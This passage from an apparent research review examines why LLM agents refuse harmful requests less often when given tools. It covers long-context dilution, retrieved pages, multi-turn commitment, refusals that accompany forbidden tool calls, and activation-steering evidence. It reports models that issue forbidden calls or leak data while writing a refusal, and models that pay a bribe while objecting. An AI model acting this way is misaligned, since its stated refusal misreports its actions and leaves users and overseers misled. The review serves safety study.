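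Pressure could still widen the gap if it has more effect when the model can act. In chat, a model can only describe how someone might change a grade, so complying does little to advance the task ($T$ is small) and raising $w$ makes little difference. With a change_grade function, a single call completes the task, so the same increase in $w$ could be enough to make the model comply.

Some of the KU Leuven results fit this version of the explanation. Once the models could see tool schemas, switching from a milder system prompt to the full agent prompt lowered refusal in all eight models, by about 2 to 16 points. However, the full prompt also told the models to issue tool calls, so it may have made them more inclined to do so without making the task seem more important. Adding the schemas also usually lowered refusal more than switching prompts did. Pressure can therefore widen a gap that tools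 have already created, but nobody has shown that it causes the gap in the first place.

Researchers could separate pressure to finish from a tendency to call tools by giving a model the same harmful request with one of three additions to the system prompt: an urgent deadline that doesn't mention tools, encouragement to use tools with nothing at stake, or neutral text of the same length. They would test each version with and without tools, and do the same with matched benign requests. If the deadline reduced refusals more with tools than without them, and didn't increase tool calls on benign requests, pressure to finish would explain part of the refusal gap. If only the encouragement reduced refusals, and it also increased tool calls on benign requests, the tendency to call tools would be the better explanation.

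## Long contexts and retrieved material

An agent's context grows as it works. The grade request is one sentence, but after a few tool calls, thousands of words of student records and school policy may follow it. This growth could weaken refusal in three ways, even without a deadline or a target.

1. The harmful request becomes a small share of what the model reads. Irrelevant filler should then lower refusal, and repeating the request just before the reply should raise it again.
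2. Safety instructions, which usually come at the start of the context, end up far from the reply. Moving the same instructions to the end should then raise refusal, and more so in a long context than in a short one.
3. Earlier steps set a pattern, so that after several tool calls another one is the natural continuation. A history of compliance should then lower refusal more than an equally long history of something else.

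The first of these, dilution, has a simple basis in how attention works. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it reads. If the request has $m$ tokens with a score of $s$ each, and the other $n$ tokens have a score of 0, the request's share is

$$\frac{m\,e^{s}}{m\,e^{s} + n}.$$

Suppose the request has 50 tokens. If the head scores all tokens alike ($s = 0$), the request's share of attention falls from 4.8 percent among 1,000 other tokens to 0.05 percent among 100,000. If the head strongly favors the request ($s = 8$), the share falls only from 99 to 60 percent. Models could therefore differ in how much a long context affects them, but on this account more filler should either lower refusal or leave it unchanged.

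### Harmful tasks with added filler

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of filler to AgentHarm tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to call, so that failures would be more likely to come from length than from difficulty. The filler was random tokens, passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks that the model should ignore. They placed it either between the system prompt and the task or after the task.

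With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved differently:

- GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 percent without filler to nearly 40 percent at 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent. The paper's abstract puts it at about 10 percent with 200,000 tokens, but the results section says it fell by half.
- DeepSeek-V3.1's fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens and then jumped as the context approached the model's limit.
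- GPT-5's was very high without filler and stayed high.

Simple dilution doesn't predict the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals. The fall in Grok's refusals may also have little to do with whether the requests were harmful, because the filler damaged both models' ability to do the tasks. Grok's score on harmless tasks dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's dropped from 80 to 40 percent. A model this impaired may refuse because it has lost track of the task, or give an incoherent answer that the judge doesn't count as a refusal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the added refusals.

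They report how the filler's position affected task scores, but not how it affected refusal. In GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, filler before the task lowered scores less than filler after it, probably because the task stayed closer to the point where the model had to act. Filler before the task also separates it from the system prompt, so measuring refusal there could have helped test the second idea, that safety instructions weaken with distance. That idea remains largely untested.

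### More tool calls and a repeated request

Dilution has more support from models that process images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* took harmful requests that each model had refused without tools and counted the tool calls it made when it had them. The models almost never failed to refuse when they made no calls, but they failed steadily more often with one, two, and three or more. In one case, Qwen3-VL refused to explain how to disable a door lock when it had no tools, but explained it after making five tool calls.

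Despite this pattern, the calls may not have caused the failures. The models determined how many calls to make, and a model that is going to refuse is unlikely to inspect the image first. Runs without calls would therefore be mostly refusals even if tool results had no effect.

The researchers also repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. Failures fell in every model, by 7.6 percent on average. If this is a relative reduction, like most of the paper's percentages, it comes to about 3 percentage points, or about half of the 5.7-point rise that tools had caused. Dilution would produce this result. But repeating a request might also prompt a model to reconsider it in a short context, and the comparison had no short-context control.

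Tool results may also change how a reply begins. Among requests that the models refused both with and without tools, 18.6 percent of replies without tools and 52.3 percent of replies with tools opened by describing the image. The rest opened with a direct refusal or a safety concern. If refusals depend on their first few words, as Qi and colleagues found in older chat models, a description could displace those words much as a tool call might. However, all of these replies still ended in refusal, so opening with a description doesn't always prevent one.

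### Retrieved text and the amount of it

Search results can weaken refusal even when nobody has planted instructions in them. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without access to Wikipedia or the web. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks the models refused on SafeArena, a benchmark of misuse by web agents. The web column shows results for one of the two web agents tested. The last column shows results with added instructions to check for ethical problems before searching and before answering.

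| Model | No retrieval | Web | Wikipedia | Wikipedia with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 67 | 62 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 62 | 65 | 75 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 61 | 63 | 79 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 57 | 68 | 70 |

Most of these models are small, and larger models seem to be less affected. In a separate comparison of Gemma models, access to Wikipedia lowered refusal on SafeArena by 58 points for the model with 1 billion parameters and by 21 points for the one with 27 billion.

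To test whether the amount of text matters, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B either a single document or up to ten documents at each of four search steps. The single document caused most of the drop in refusal, and the additional documents lowered refusal only slightly further. If dilution were the cause, the additional text should have had a much larger effect.

The researchers conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its volume. But they did not test a model in the same agent software without giving it documents. The agents' prompts told them to search and then answer, and Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions may have crowded out safety considerations. Some of the drop could therefore come from having a tool and being told to use it.

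### Relevant and irrelevant pages

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), from the same Singapore team as *Before Retrieval Begins*, separated these influences. It paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and rated each page for its relevance to the request and for its stance, from opposing the harmful act to helping with it. It also varied how the page reached the model. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the table gives the average scores for eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

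| Page | How it reached the model | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.80 |
| Relevant | Pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant | Fetched in an earlier, harmless turn | 2.44 |
| Relevant | Fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Irrelevant | Fetched in response to the harmful request | 1.72 |

Pasting a relevant page into the prompt, with no tool call, produced about three-quarters of the increase from 1.80 to 2.66, so most of the increase comes from reading the page. Having the model fetch the page in response to the harmful request added about 0.2 points. The researchers call this addition commitment bias because they think a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it. An irrelevant page fetched the same way had no harmful effect on average.

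Relevant pages raised harmfulness even when they argued against the act. Harmfulness averaged 2.25 with opposing pages and 2.91 with pages that directly helped. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote one after reading a fire-safety page that explained how to respond to such threats and gave no instructions for writing them. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the topic activates related knowledge the model already has. In two Qwen models, 88 to 90 percent of the three-word sequences in such harmful replies didn't appear in the page. *LongSafety* (2025) proposes a similar explanation, alongside distraction, for chat models that read long documents, though it draws on individual cases.

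Opposing pages had a much weaker effect on some closed models. The effect was 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. Commitment bias appeared in five of the six closed models tested and reversed in DeepSeek-V3.

Another test kept the length of the retrieved text constant. The researchers took 50 requests per model for which an opposing page had made the reply more harmful, and measured the probability that the reply would begin with words typical of a refusal.

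| Page in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Relevant, opposing the act | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The same page with the harmful terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Irrelevant, of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The irrelevant page lowered the probability by only 6 to 13 points, so length can explain little of the 62- to 65-point drop with a relevant page. The requests were chosen from those on which the relevant page had already caused harm, which exaggerates its effect, but the irrelevant page had no effect on average in the larger comparison either.

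The contrast is less clear because the prompts told the model to fetch the page and carry out the harmful request "based on the content". If the page was about something else, a model might have declined because the page was no help, not because the request was harmful. Such a reply gets a low harmfulness score, and it could begin with "Unfortunately" or "I", which both counted as refusal words. A cleaner test would place irrelevant text in the context without telling the model to use it.

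In the image study, a zoom tool that returned the original image unchanged led to almost the same failure rate as a working one (34.2 compared with 34.0 percent). The researchers conclude that calling a tool matters more than what it returns. This result is compatible with the importance of relevance, because the unchanged image was still relevant to the harmful request and the test therefore can't show what an irrelevant result would have done.

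### Refusal over several turns

If models have a commitment bias, complying with one step makes it harder for them to refuse the next. Chat experiments provide some support for this. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked eight models ambiguous cybersecurity questions, sometimes after a fabricated history in which the assistant had twice accepted or twice refused the same question. The models complied 75.3 percent of the time with no history, 81.0 percent after acceptances and 57.8 percent after refusals. In a smaller test with histories of equal length, compliance was 42 percent after refusals, 68 percent after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request, and 77 percent after it had accepted a related one.

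The content of the history therefore mattered even when its length stayed the same, as the third idea predicts. But refusals changed later behavior more than acceptances did, so an early refusal might protect an agent more than early compliance endangers it. In another part of the study, a longer conversation that worked through the task in stages lowered compliance from 74.2 to 57.2 percent. More than half of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal referred to the earlier dialogue, compared with about 5 percent of those that still complied. The longer history seems to have made the purpose clearer in these cases.

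An agent's earlier choices can also persist in either direction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested rule-following over two turns. When DeepSeek had followed a rule without any pressure, it kept to the rule in 25 percent of cases after a manager ordered otherwise. When it had already resisted a manager's pressure in the first turn, it kept to the rule in 95 percent. Selection could explain part of this difference, because the cases in which a model resists pressure once are probably those in which it is most inclined to follow the rule. The study also concerns rules set by an employer, not harmful requests.

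Measurements from longer interactions are harder to interpret because the user usually keeps pressing the model to comply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which refused at first became much more likely to comply as an adversarial user continued the chat. The paper suggests that earlier concessions reinforce later ones, but the user's persistence could also explain the increase. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with tools in interactions that averaged 14.7 turns, with adversarial users who adapted to each reply. Some failures came only after several safe steps. The rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 2 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 58 percent in Mistral Large 3, so sustained pressure doesn't weaken refusal in every model.

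Without such a user, a run's length seems to matter less. In the full AgentHarm runs by Rodríguez and colleagues, four models refused more often than they did in a single reply, and the other four refused less often. If refusal generally eroded over a run, most of the models should have refused less often. Some agents in the filler experiment also refused after making at least one tool call, and long contexts made these late refusals a larger share of the total, especially in Grok.

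### The gap in short prompts

Growing contexts can't explain the whole refusal gap, because Rodríguez and colleagues found a gap in the models' first replies, before any tool had returned a result.

Tool schemas lengthen the prompt, but perhaps too little for dilution to explain why refusal weakens. They probably add a few thousand tokens at most, and in the filler experiment Grok's refusals began to fall only after 5,000 tokens. Gong and colleagues also found, with harmless requests, that adding unrelated text as long as a tool schema made Qwen3-8B less likely to open with a tool call. To settle the point, researchers could repeat the tool-exposure step with the schemas replaced by equally long text unrelated to tools. If refusal stayed at its chat level, schema length couldn't explain the weakening.

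## Whether refusing in words also stops the call

In chat, a model can refuse in words alone, but with tools it also has to withhold the call. An agent asked to raise a student's grade could write that it can't do so without the teacher's approval and still call change_grade. This should almost never happen if the model makes a single decision about a harmful request and expresses it either in prose or by withholding the call. If it decides separately what to write and what to call, refusals and harmful calls should often occur together, and safety training on written replies might improve what it writes without affecting what it calls.

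### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

*Mind the GAP* measures how often this happens. Cartagena and Teixeira had six frontier models act as assistants in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the model had four or five mock tools whose data included planted personal details. The users' improper requests ranged from plainly asking for restricted data to inventing an emergency. The researchers used fixed rules to decide whether each call was forbidden and pattern matching to detect refusals in the final reply.

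For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden calls the model attempted. The run counts as a GAP case if

$$\text{refusal}(x) \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{personal data}(x) \;\wedge\; F(x) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if the final reply refuses and reveals none of the planted details, but the model attempted at least one forbidden call. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it had also queried restricted clinical data and exported a document. If the reply reveals personal data after a forbidden call, the run counts as a leak instead.

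The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome under the neutral system prompt.

| Model | Any forbidden call | Forbidden call and written refusal | Forbidden call and leaked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 21 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 4 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 4 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 7 | 57 |

GPT-5.2 refused in words in about 30 percent of the runs where it made a forbidden call, and the other five models did so in roughly 5 to 11 percent. A split between words and calls can therefore explain only a minority of the failures. A low GAP rate doesn't show that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses would score zero.

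A written refusal can still be a poor sign that the model withheld the call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3 percent). Under the same prompt, Claude attempted a forbidden call in 7.2 percent of the runs where it refused in words.

These rates probably overstate the split. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and returned a denial. If the model then said it couldn't provide the data, it may have looked as though it refused. The published percentages imply about 1,000 GAP cases across all system prompts, and 511 appear to come from the two-thirds of runs without blocking. The runs with blocking therefore produced about as many cases from half as many runs. Without blocking, about 10 percent of the runs with a forbidden call ended in a written refusal.

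*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overall rate in a broader test. It gave 30 models improper workplace requests in five languages, such as hiding female applicants from a hiring search. A judge model read each final reply together with the calls. Models made a substantive call in about 16,800 cases, and in 8.6 percent of these the judge found a harmful action accompanied by a refusal or an ethical objection. For example, Qwen3-14B tried to pay a bribe while objecting that it was illegal.

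The rate varied from zero in several models to 50.4 percent in Llama-4-Scout, and Llama-3.1-8B alone produced about 600 of the roughly 1,440 cases. When the researchers replayed the calls in a mock company, 69 percent of these cases changed its records or settings. The overall rate is uncertain. In a check against human labels, a third of the cases the judge had put in this category didn't belong there, and the judge had missed a few that did. Adjusting for these errors gives an estimate of 12.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.9 to 24.1.

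### Refusals that come too late

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but they score only the reply that follows the last tool call. A model might query the patient records, see what they contain, and then decline to pass them on. The query is still a violation, but the model would have made two decisions in sequence, the second after seeing new information, and the same internal process could have produced both.

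The researchers acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains most cases. When the system prompt contained safety reminders, 167 of the 219 GAP cases involved exactly one forbidden call, which they consider hard to attribute to exploration. However, we'd also expect a single call if a model explored once and then refused.

They find stronger evidence of a split in some of GPT-5.2's runs. The model wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply in place of sensitive details, such as social security numbers, while passing the real values to a tool. Looking at the data first can't explain this, because the model protected the data in one place and exposed it in another. But the model may have been following an ordinary convention of showing people masked values and giving software the real ones it needs to work. If so, it misjudged where the data may go, which isn't necessarily evidence of two separate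 safety processes.

*Before Retrieval Begins* comes closer to ruling out that the model changed its mind. In its main experiment with the page-fetching tool, seven open models made 1,274 calls in response to harmful requests. For 33.6 percent of those calls (about 428), the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. The researchers counted only objections to harm, not complaints about missing access. According to the paper, the model declines in words after it has already issued the call.

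Many of these refusals probably came before the model had read the page. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, 46.6 percent of the calls came with a refusal, but 86.8 percent of the answers that followed a call were harmful, so at least a third of the calls must have come with a refusal and still led to a harmful answer. Those refusals can't have been the final answers, so the model probably wrote them before reading the page, when it had learned nothing new since making the call.

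This pattern fits the format explanation well, because the model makes the call first and refuses once it can write prose. In that case the tool-call format delays the refusal but doesn't prevent it. The model also gave harmful answers after refusing, so the problem isn't limited to a mismatch between words and calls. A model that refuses in one turn can still comply in the next, especially after it has read a page relevant to the harmful request.

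### Steering the written refusal

If written refusals and withheld calls share a cause, strengthening the internal signal for refusal should also reduce harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by computing two directions at the decision position. The text-refusal direction comes from requests given to the model without a tool, and separates those it refused from those it answered. It excludes replies that only cited missing abilities. The calling direction separates harmful requests that led the model to call the tool from those that didn't.

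The text-refusal direction pointed against the calling direction in all seven models, so activations typical of written refusal tended to accompany withheld calls. To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers steered each model along the text-refusal direction and along a random direction at the same strength, then subtracted the random direction's effect on the call rate. The table shows the results and how often a written refusal accompanied a harmful call.

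| Model | Harmful calls with a written refusal (%) | Change in calls from steering (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 46.6 | −71.4 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 44.0 | −33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2 | +11.9 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 27.5 | +0.2 (saturated) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.7 | 0.0 (saturated) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 (floor) |

The test is uninformative for the models in the last three rows, so their zeros and near-zero don't show that refusal and calling are unrelated. In the saturated cases, the random direction alone moved the call rate about as far as it could go, so the refusal direction couldn't do more. The paper doesn't define "floor", but Mistral-7B called the tool for only 23 of 296 harmful requests, so steering had almost no calls to remove.

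The other four models differ greatly. Steering Mistral-Nemo along its text-refusal direction eliminated most of its harmful calls, so the signal behind its written refusals can stop a call if it's strong enough. The model wrote a refusal alongside nearly half of its harmful calls, which would otherwise strongly suggest that it decides separately what to write and whether to make the call. In Qwen, steering increased calls, which a single shared decision can't easily explain.

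The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model in an exploratory analysis, so the largest effects may be exaggerated. They also don't state clearly whether they steered toward or away from refusal. They describe Qwen's response as having the opposite sign, which suggests that they steered toward refusal and expected calls to fall, but they also mention a negative dose for two models without explaining what the negative sign means.

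The fine-tuning experiment in the same paper gives some independent support. Text-only refusal training reduced harmful calls most in Mistral-Nemo, then in Hermes and Llama-3.1-8B, and increased them in Qwen. The models ranked in the same order in the steering test. With only four models, the match could be luck, and Qwen's training had damaged its tool use. But the match suggests that the link between written refusal and calling is real and varies between models. Training probably affects the strength of the link, since Hermes-3-8B is built on Llama-3.1-8B but responded much more strongly in both tests.

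### Judging an action and choosing it

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related split between judging that an action is forbidden and choosing not to take it. They gave three open models (24 to 32 billion parameters) tasks in a simulated workspace with explicit policies. One version of each scenario asked the model to allow or block an action, and the other asked it to choose among tool calls.

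In 60 test scenarios, the action was possible but forbidden. In 16 of them, Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it. Mistral-Small did the same in 35 scenarios, and Gemma-3-27B in all 60. The researchers found one direction that pushed the judgment towards "block" and another that reduced the preference for the forbidden action. At matched strength, the first direction had only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as much effect on the model's choice of action as the second.

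The judgment direction may mostly control which word the model writes and reveal little about how it evaluates harm, because the researchers derived it from the difference in probability between the words "ALLOW" and "BLOCK". A second test avoids this problem by replacing the model's internal state with its state in a matched scenario that had the opposite policy. In all three models, the swap barely affected which action the model chose later, as long as the written judgment stayed the same.

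However, when Chen and colleagues added a written "block" verdict to the prompt, all three models' preferences changed strongly. A written refusal might therefore influence a later call, because the model reads its own words as it continues, but it can't influence a call the model has already made. Whether the refusal comes before or after the call could then matter as much as how closely the two decisions are linked internally.

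The scenarios involve breaches of stated workplace policies, such as missing consent or approval, and the study measures which of the listed calls the model prefers, not which calls it issues. A model that refuses in words to help with a threat or a fraud may be more likely to withhold the call too.

### Withheld calls that aren't refusals

The link can also fail in the other direction, when a model makes no call but still helps with the harmful request. *Before Retrieval Begins* accounts for this by dividing the rate of harmful responses into two parts:

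$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call}).$$

Mistral-7B looks safest if we count only calls. It fetched the page for 23 of 296 harmful requests, or 7.8 percent, and all 23 responses were harmful. For the other 273 requests, it answered from what it already knew, and 176 of those answers were harmful, or 64.5 percent. The overall rate is

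$$0.078 \times 1 + 0.922 \times 0.645 \approx 0.672,$$

so 67.2 percent of the requests ended in a harmful response. The table gives the same breakdown for all seven models, as percentages of all harmful requests.

| Model | Made the call | Harmful response after a call | Harmful response without a call | All harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 78.0 | 0.7 | 78.7 |
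| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 64.9 | 4.7 | 69.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 54.4 | 1.4 | 55.7 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 30.4 | 12.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 32.8 |

Mistral-7B's low call rate probably came from something about the form of the requests rather than their harmfulness. The model called the tool for only 7.5 percent of the fully neutral versions, although it readily fetched pages when asked for a plain summary.

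Mistral-7B is also an extreme case. Harmful responses without a call add 11.2 points to the average harm rate across the seven models, but only about 3 points if we leave Mistral-7B out. The two Llama models never gave a harmful response when they withheld the call, so for them withholding the call was a fairly good sign of a safe outcome.

Making the call isn't always a failure either, since about half of Llama-3.2-3B's responses after a call were safe. Counting calls works better for requests such as the grade change, where the call itself does the harm and a prose answer can't. Even then, a model that withholds the call may make it once it has an approval number.

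### One decision or two

The evidence suggests that refusing in words and withholding a call are partly linked. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a third of the harmful calls came with a refusal, so the two can't always come from one decision. But they aren't completely separate either, because training on written refusals reduced calls in models that could still use the tool normally, and steering along the text-refusal direction also reduced calls.

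A single refusal signal could still produce much of this behavior if stopping a call takes a stronger signal than writing a refusal does. Suppose a model writes a refusal when the signal $r$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and withholds the call only when $r$ exceeds a higher threshold $c$:

- If $r < t$, the model makes the call and doesn't object.
- If $t < r < c$, it makes the call and also refuses in words.
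- If $r > c$, it refuses and makes no call.

A call prior would raise $c$ without changing $t$. This version fits Mistral-Nemo, where refusals often accompanied calls but steering stopped most of those calls. It doesn't fit Qwen2.5-7B, where steering increased calls. Gupta and colleagues also think a shared process operates in three of their five models, with the tool setting suppressing an existing safety signal instead of switching to a separate circuit.

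Cartagena and Teixeira propose that the two decisions are partly separate and that safety training mostly affects the one about text. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and acknowledge that their experiments can't confirm it. In support, they argue that safety reminders affect text more readily than calls, but their evidence for this is weak. They note that the models attempted forbidden calls about equally often whether or not the software blocked them, which tests the effect of blocking rather than the effect of the reminders. The reminders did reduce forbidden calls in all six models.

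If the decisions to refuse in words and to make a call are partly separate, the explanations based on training become more plausible. Safety training on conversations could teach a model what to write but do less to control its calls, and later tool training could make harmful calls more likely while leaving written refusals intact. The models that Yang and colleagues trained to search fit this pattern when they kept refusing in words but wrote harmful queries. The format explanation doesn't need separate decisions, because a call that comes before the first sentence can go through without the refusal that would otherwise have prevented it.

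A refusal that accompanies a call is evidence against explanations in which the model fails to notice the harm. A model that objects to a request before seeing any tool results has recognized the harm, so neither ordinary-looking operations nor a long context can have hidden it completely. But this applies only to the minority of harmful calls that come with an objection. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest refusal gap in the experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues, 11.5 percent of harmful calls came with an objection with the page-fetching tool and 37.6 percent did in *Lumen-bench*. We can't tell whether the model noticed the harm in the remaining calls.

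Cartagena and Teixeira have released the full conversations from their runs, including intermediate messages that contain both refusals and calls, which they didn't score for text safety. Sorting these messages by whether the refusal or the call came first would show how often a model writes a refusal and then makes the call anyway. If this is rare, the order of output explains much of the apparent split, but if it is common, there is a much stronger case that models make separate decisions about what to write and whether to make the call.

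## Whether the model still registers harm when it has tools

Models make most harmful tool calls without writing any objection, so researchers have to look in the activations for signs that the model registers the harm. Those signs should fade if having tools keeps the model from registering harm, but remain as refusals disappear if tools instead change how it responds to harm.

According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, a model that no longer represents the harm needs more or better safety data, while a model that represents the harm but doesn't act on it needs a repair to the step between representing harm and refusing. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because the model complies in both.

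### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Harm and refusal usually occur together in chat, so a direction computed from harmful and benign requests could track either one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a trading strategy.

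The researchers tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read their activations at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the decision position, which comes a few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly.

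At the end of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests. At the decision position, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused, so those same requests were closer to the harmless ones it accepted. The models seem to register harm as they read the request and form a refusal over the next few tokens. When the researchers deleted those tokens from the prompt, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent, and the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 17 points.

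Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Steering harmless requests along either direction could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94 percent with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. Because both directions caused refusals, you couldn't tell from refusals alone what each one represents.

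Researchers tested this by adding a question after each request that asked whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, so judging a request harmful meant giving the agreeable answer. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". With harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No", but reversing the refusal direction didn't.

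The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had little effect otherwise, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Steering the whole prompt could make the word "No" more likely without changing the model's judgment. That would fit their view that the refusal direction carries surface signals, but it makes it harder to compare how the two directions affect judgment.

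None of these prompts included tools, but two of the results suggest what tools might do. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal often stayed high, though persuasive rewording sometimes made the model register a harmful request as harmless. The researchers also found that later training can remove refusals without removing the recognition of harm. After they fine-tuned a model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it began to accept new ones, but its harm signal barely changed.

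### Harm signals with and without tools

Rodríguez and colleagues compared two harm directions in each of eight models, one computed from chat prompts and the other from prompts that told the model to act by calling tools. They used harm directions rather than refusal directions because six of the models refused nearly every harmful request in chat, which left too few accepted requests to compute a chat refusal direction.

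The KU Leuven team read activations at the decision position in the deepest layer they measured. They scored each request with directions computed without that request, then tested each direction on prompts from the other setting. The table shows the AUROC for separating harmful from benign requests and the cosine similarity between each model's two directions.

| Model | Chat direction on tool prompts | Tool direction on chat prompts | Cosine |
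|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.923 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.913 | 0.941 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.894 | 0.940 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.879 | 0.881 | 0.22 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.825 | 0.839 | 0.25 |

Models still carry the information that a request is harmful when they have tools. An activation direction learned from chat prompts ranked a random harmful tool prompt above a random benign one 76 to 91 percent of the time, and a direction learned from tool prompts did the same for chat prompts 73 to 94 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests when told to act, but a direction computed from its tool prompts still separated harmful from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.892.

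Tools do seem to change how the model represents harm. The direction that separates harmful from benign prompts when the model has tools differs from the one that separates them when it doesn't. Cosines between the two were much lower than the 0.94 to 0.99 between directions computed from separate halves of the requests in one setting, so the difference isn't noise. Both directions can separate the prompts because harmful and benign prompts differ along many dimensions. In most models, the two directions grew less similar in deeper layers.

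The chat direction also worked worse on tool prompts than on chat prompts in every model. The drop was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.947 to 0.809. If that model's refusals depend on the chat direction, they rely on a weaker signal when it has tools. But the difference between directions doesn't predict the refusal gap. Qwen3-32B's directions were fairly similar, yet its refusal rate fell by 67 points, while Gemma-4-31B's were much less similar and its rate fell by 27.

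The harm signal can weaken even when the AUROC is good, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If tools lowered every request's harm reading (its projection onto the harm direction) by the same amount, the AUROC wouldn't change. In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, 81 to 100 percent of requests had a lower reading with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether this drop was specific to harm by measuring the shift along 400 random directions, relative to the normal spread of activations along each. The harm direction's shift fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so tools moved activations about as much along a typical random direction as along the harm direction.

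A general shift of this kind might also explain why Gupta and colleagues found less activity along a refusal-related direction in four of their five models when tools were present. It could reconcile the KU Leuven results with those of Hahm and colleagues, whose chat-trained probe classified harmful web tasks as benign just before the reply. The shift could lower the scores of all tool prompts below the probe's cutoff while harmful prompts still scored higher than benign ones.

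Much of the internal change occurs when the model is shown tool schemas. Rodríguez and colleagues built a refusal direction from two kinds of tool prompt, one that asked for prose and one that told the model to act. On a scale where chat is 0 and the instruction to act is 1, most of the movement along this direction occurred when the model was shown the tools but still had to answer in prose. This matches the drop in refusals when the model is shown tools. It's weaker evidence of a change specific to refusal, though, since long schemas probably move activations along other directions too.

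### A higher threshold for refusing

Even a general shift could reduce refusals if the rest of the computation doesn't correct for it. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the chance of refusal against the harm reading in each setting. If lower readings were the only cause, the models would refuse equally often at equal readings, with or without tools.

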